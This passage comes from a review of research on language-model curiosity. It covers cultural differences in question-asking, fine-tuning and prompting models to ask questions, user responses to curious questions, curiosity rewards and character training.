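If half the viewers hold a belief that leads them to say "sad" 90% of the time, and the other half hold one that leads them to say it 10% of the time, the first belief gets 90% of the credit for each "sad" answer. This stops the training from averaging the two groups into a single viewer who says "sad" half the time.

On OpinionQA, this reduced the divergence to 0.020, compared with 0.035 for the best alternative. Li and colleagues could check the beliefs themselves only on artificial data, where they had set the rules the simulated people followed. On real surveys, nobody knows whether people hold the listed beliefs. The method also needs people's answers for training, so it doesn't reward a belief that explains none of them.

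Some questions about contested values have right answers. A survey of the fishermen can show whether most of them thought the tax was fair, even though there is no answer key for whether it is fair. Developers could use the reward for stated confidence on such questions to train a model to say how sure it is about what a group believes, without having it decide who is right. They would still need a record of the group's views to score the answers, and the groups missing from a model's training text are often the ones nobody has surveyed.

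## Training models to ask questions

A model trained to state its confidence could tell a fisherman that it is only guessing what he thinks of the harbour tax, and it could also ask him. Asking helps only if the model doesn't already know the answer and its reply depends on what he says. Most studies of model curiosity measure something simpler, such as how often a model asks questions or whether its questions resemble people's.

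### Comparing questions from 18 countries

For *The Curious Case of Curiosity across Human Cultures and LLMs*, Borah, Jin and Mihalcea (2025) collected about 4,500 questions that people in 18 countries had posted on Yahoo! Answers, on 16 topics such as pets, politics and family. They used a translation program to translate the non-English questions into English. For each country, they then told six models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Llama 3 8B, to assume they came from that country and write ten questions on each topic.

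They compared four features of style. Ambiguity is the share of words that have several meanings, such as "bank", or can be more than one part of speech. Rhetorical devices include repetition, alliteration and metaphor. A question counts as open-ended if it starts with a word such as "what" or "why" and a language model judges that it has no direct answer. Cohesion measures how closely neighboring sentences are connected:

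$$C = \frac{1}{3}\bigl(L + \min(1, T) + S\bigr)$$

Here $L$ is the share of words that neighboring sentences have in common, $T$ is the number of linking words (such as "however") per sentence, and $S$ is how similar the sentences are in meaning. The formula needs at least two sentences, so it suits a long post better than a one-line question.

People's questions scored higher on ambiguity and cohesion, while the models' questions were more often open-ended. The models' questions also varied less from country to country, with a standard deviation of 0.029 compared with 0.0785 for people's. Some of that difference may be noise, because averages of small samples vary more by chance. Thailand and Vietnam had only 52 human questions each, whereas each model wrote 160 for every country.

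The models' style was closest to that of people in Western countries and furthest from that of people in East Asia. Overall, Llama 3 8B was the closest to people and GPT-5 the furthest. Borah, Jin and Mihalcea suspect that heavier post-training makes the larger models' questions more generic, but they didn't test this.

The questions also differed in outlook. People often asked about other countries. Someone in Brazil wanted to know which side others would support in a war between the United States and Russia, and someone in Britain asked how the world would be different if Britain had won the War of 1812. Llama's questions were about the country it was writing for, such as how French couples usually celebrate their first anniversary. The instructions probably contributed to this, since they told the model to write from the country's cultural context, while the Yahoo users had no such instruction.

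To compare interests, the researchers ranked each country's topics by how many questions people there had posted about them, then had the models rank the same topics. Only Llama 3 8B's rankings had a positive average correlation with people's, and it was weak (0.17). But the human rankings look unreliable. For India, Australia, Brazil, Britain and the Philippines, the top topics are in alphabetical order, starting with arts and humanities, beauty and style, and business and finance. That would happen if many topics had the same number of questions, and the order would then be a poor measure of what people there wanted to know.

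### Teaching a model to ask

Borah, Jin and Mihalcea then fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on questions from Brazil, Britain and the Philippines, where the models had matched people poorly. The questions came from Yahoo! Answers, Reddit forums for the three countries, or both. The researchers adjusted all of the model's parameters in some versions and trained only adapters, which are small sets of added parameters, in others.

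They also tried two training objectives. In the first, the model learned to write a question that someone from a given country might ask. In the second, the model learned to respond to a remark with a question, using remarks that GPT-4o had invented to lead to each question. For example, a question about a half-remembered children's book followed a remark about reading to a daughter.

These choices produced 24 trained versions. The best ones narrowed the gap in style between the model and people by up to 50%. Adapters worked better than full fine-tuning, Reddit worked better than Yahoo! Answers, and the second objective worked better than the first. The results for topics were much weaker. Only two of the 24 versions matched people's rankings better than a simple prompt did, and 17 correlated negatively with those rankings. Tests of the trained models covered only the three training countries,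 so they don't show whether a model would learn to ask questions like people from a country it hadn't trained on.

Next they tested whether the model would ask questions without being told to. They told it only that it was a curious agent interested in cultural awareness, then gave it 70 statements such as "Maria refused to shake hands at the event." The adapter version asked a question in 75% of cases and the fully fine-tuned version in 20%. The original model, which had only the prompt, never asked one. The fully fine-tuned version often said it was interested in something but continued without asking about it.

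The adapter version had learned to answer a remark with a question, which is what this test rewards. All 70 statements invited a question, so a model that always asked one would have scored 100%. The two fine-tuned versions were also trained on different data (Reddit alone for the adapters, both sources for the other), so the gap between 75% and 20% may not be due to the adapters alone.

One comparison comes closer to testing whether the model asks because information is missing. The adapter version asked about 27 of the 30 statements about culture, and about 29 when the researchers removed the country's name. When told that hospitality in the Philippines takes unusual forms, it explained a Filipino concept that it called "amor-proper", apparently a garbled version of *amor propio*, or self-esteem. Without the country's name, it asked what was unique about hospitality in the user's culture.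 A change in two statements out of 30 is very little evidence, and the garbled explanation suggests that the model should have asked a question even when the country was named.

### Whether the questions improve answers

The researchers also tested whether asking questions helps a model with cultural norms. NormAd tests knowledge of etiquette in different countries, CulturalBench covers customs in 45 regions, and Cultural Commonsense uses fill-in-the-blank questions, such as whether it is rare or common for adults in Iran to live with their parents.

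| Method | NormAd | CulturalBench | Cultural Commonsense |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model answers directly | 70.5% | 64.7% | 48.5% |
| Original model writes questions and answers them first | 72.1% | 67.6% | 49.6% |
| Fine-tuned model writes the questions, original model answers | 71.1% | 68.2% | 56.2% |
| Same, with fine-tuning on questions for each test | 78.8% | 68.1% | 57.2% |

The gains in the second row came without extra training, but they don't show that asking questions helps. The model answered its own questions, so it received no new information. Writing notes before choosing an answer may have produced the gains, and the experiment didn't include a version in which the model wrote equally long notes without questions.

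In the third row, the original model still answers, so the fine-tuning can only help through the questions. Compared with the questions in the second row, the fine-tuned model's questions lowered the NormAd score by 1 point and raised the CulturalBench score by 0.6 points, or about seven more correct answers out of 1,227. The gain of 6.5 points on Cultural Commonsense is the best evidence here that better questions can help. The high NormAd score in the last row is harder to interpret, because the model apparently trained on questions that GPT-4o wrote about the test's own stories.

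A later experiment, *CuriousTogether* (Borah, Bhatti and colleagues, 2026), includes the missing comparison, though with prompted models instead of trained ones. The researchers had several copies of a model discuss a problem. They gave two groups the same instructions, except that one group had to ask a question about missing information or an overlooked assumption, while the other reviewed the reasoning directly. When the models assigned jobs such as coding and scheduling to men and women, asking questions reduced stereotyped assignments in both models tested this way. The results on reasoning tasks were mixed.

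The main experiment compared curious and non-curious groups less strictly, using six models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. The curious groups did better on seven of eight tasks, but only three differences remained statistically significant after correction for the number of tests. The rate of stereotyped assignments fell by 14.9 percentage points. Accuracy rose by 1.0 point on common-sense questions and fell by 0.8 on questions that require several facts, both changes well within what chance could produce. These results are roughly what one would expect, because a question can make a model reconsider an assumption, but copies of the same model can't supply a viewpoint that none of them has learned.

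### Questions in real conversations

When a model asks a person a question, the answer can contain information the model lacks. In *What Makes a Question Curious?*, Borah, Ramchandar and colleagues (2026) studied the questions models ask in four public collections of conversations. They counted a question as curious if it asked about missing knowledge, causes, alternatives, the user's assumptions, another person's perspective or what would happen if circumstances changed. "What assumptions are you making?" counts, but "What format should I use?" and "Would you like me to continue?" don't. GPT-5 mini sorted the questions, and people agreed with it 92% of the time on whether a question was curious.

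| Collection | Curious, of all apparent questions | Curious, of real questions to the user | Difference in curious replies | Difference in reply length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildChat | 26% | 39% | +12.1 points | +11.3 words |
| ShareGPT | 22% | 29% | +13.7 points | +3.3 words |
| LMSYS-Chat-1M | 17% | 21% | +9.5 points | +5.9 words |
| OASST1 | 24% | 28% | +1.5 points | −0.2 words |

(The last two columns compare users' replies to curious questions with their replies to other questions.)

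The paper reports that 17 to 28% of all the models' questions were curious. That count includes many sentences that weren't questions to the user, such as dialogue in a story the model was writing. Without those, the share is 21 to 39%. In OASST1, where human volunteers wrote the assistant's replies, 28% of their questions were curious, so the models' share doesn't seem unusually low. But the models in these collections include GPT-4, Claude 2 and many weaker models, and newer ones may behave differently.

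To see how users responded, the researchers paired each curious question with another question on the same broad topic from the same model family. After curious questions, users generally wrote more and used more words associated with reasoning, and GPT-5 mini more often classified their replies as curious. The share of users who asked a question of their own was 2.0 percentage points higher in WildChat, but 1.8 points lower in ShareGPT and 3.5 points lower in LMSYS-Chat-1M.

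These differences don't show that the questions made users curious. A question about someone's assumptions takes longer to answer than one about file formats. Even after matching, the users who received curious questions were already writing longer messages with more signs of inquiry, so their own curiosity may have prompted both the model's question and their later replies. The researchers also followed a separate sample of users for five more messages. These users were curious slightly less often in the first three messages after a curious question than after another kind, but none of the five differences was clearly distinguishable from zero.

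Fifty people in the United States also compared three replies to the same message: a direct answer, a routine question and a curious question. They usually preferred the direct answer, but more often chose the curious question as the reply that would keep them thinking about the topic. They were most open to questions when the user wanted advice or was working on a creative project or research idea, and least open when the user wanted an explanation. They liked questions about the user's reasoning or about alternatives more than questions about causes.

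The direct answer always came first and the curious question last, which may have affected what participants chose. They also had to choose between an answer and a question, although a chatbot can answer and then ask.

The researchers classed a question as useful if enough participants found that it made them curious, was acceptable to ask and wasn't a burden. Of 93 curious questions, 18 were clearly useful, 39 clearly weren't and the other 36 were uncertain. That success rate is low, given that the researchers had picked many of the messages because a question seemed likely to help.

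Getting a model to ask more questions is easy by comparison. In a small trial with 80 messages, GPT-5 mini asked a curious question 1% of the time when told to answer directly, 53% when told to ask if necessary, and 84% when told to be curious. The trial didn't test whether those questions were useful.

### Filling a gap or imitating interest

A question fills a gap if the model can't already predict the answer and its reply will depend on that answer. A question can be relevant, open-ended and well phrased without meeting either condition. For instance, after a statement about the social rituals of Brazilian football, the fine-tuned Llama asked what some popular traditions were. Given the same statement, the original Llama described fans chanting, singing and dancing before and during matches. The fine-tuned version had probably learned to ask for information the model already had.

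Earlier tests of model curiosity have the same weakness. *What Would You Ask When You First Saw $a^2+b^2=c^2$?* (Javaji and Zhu, 2024) gave models statements from various subjects and told them to ask questions as if seeing each statement for the first time. The models wrote relevant and coherent questions, but a model that already knows Pythagoras' theorem can do that too.

Wan, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Personalized Multi-Turn Dialogue with Curiosity Reward*, instead reward a model for learning something about the user. If $R$ is the ordinary reward for a good conversation, $b_t$ is the model's belief about what kind of user it is talking to, and $\phi$ measures how accurate that belief is, the reward becomes

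$$r = R + \gamma\,\phi(b_{t+1}) - \phi(b_t)$$

where $\gamma$ is a number just below 1 that gives later rewards slightly less weight. Suppose a student could have any of four learning styles and the model considers them equally likely. If the student's answer to a question raises the probability of the right style from 25% to 70%, the question earns about 0.45. If the model could have predicted the answer, its belief stays the same and the question earns nothing, however interested it sounds.

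Wan and colleagues tested this in conversations about schoolwork and exercise, with language models playing the users. The model trained with the extra reward learned more about the users and adapted to them better than one trained on the ordinary reward alone. They cite a theorem showing that adding a term of this form doesn't change which behavior is best in the long run, so the extra reward should help a model discover useful questions without making it ask for the sake of asking.

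This is the most promising approach here because it rewards the model for what it learns rather than for sounding curious. But developers have to know each training user's true type to calculate the reward. If the types come from a fixed list, a question that uncovers an unlisted viewpoint earns no reward. Simulated users add another problem, because a language model can't accurately simulate someone whose views are missing from its training data.

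### Curiosity as a character trait

Some developers try to train curiosity as part of a model's general character. Anthropic's *Claude's Character* (2024) names curiosity, open-mindedness and thoughtfulness as target traits for its Claude 3 models. Anthropic described each trait in the first person, such as liking to see things from many perspectives. Claude then wrote messages relevant to each trait, produced several replies to each message and ranked the replies by how well they fitted the trait. Anthropic trained a preference model on these rankings and used it to shape Claude's behavior.

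The ranking rewards replies that Claude rates as curious. Anthropic's published description includes no check on whether a question asked for information Claude lacked or whether Claude used the answer. Anthropic reports that many people found Claude 3 more engaging, but it reports no measurement of curiosity or open-mindedness. It adds that being engaging isn't the same as having a good character, and that an excessive desire to be engaging would be a flaw. In *Claude's Constitution* (2026), a longer description of the character it wants, Anthropic promises to be open about ways Claude's behavior falls short.

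Independent researchers have measured the effects of character training, but for other traits. *Open Character Training* (Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues, 2025) gave three small models 11 personas, including sarcastic, poetic and loving ones. A larger model demonstrated each persona, and the small models learned to prefer its replies to their own. The small models then trained on 12,000 texts in which they had described themselves or talked to themselves in character.

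To measure the effect, Maiya and colleagues repeatedly told each model to adopt one of two traits without revealing which, and had another model guess the choice from the reply. After training for the same persona, the three models favored much more similar traits, and the average correlation between their trait rankings rose from 0.44 to 0.87. The test used ordinary messages from chatbot users and measured the manner of the replies, so a model could seem more inquisitive without being better at recognizing an unfamiliar viewpoint.

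Character training may not work equally well on every model. When *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents* (2026) used it to make models more cautious about risk, Google's Gemma improved only after more than about 2 million tokens of training text, and the results for Qwen were weaker. No published study appears to have measured whether character training makes a model more curious or open-minded about unfamiliar topics.
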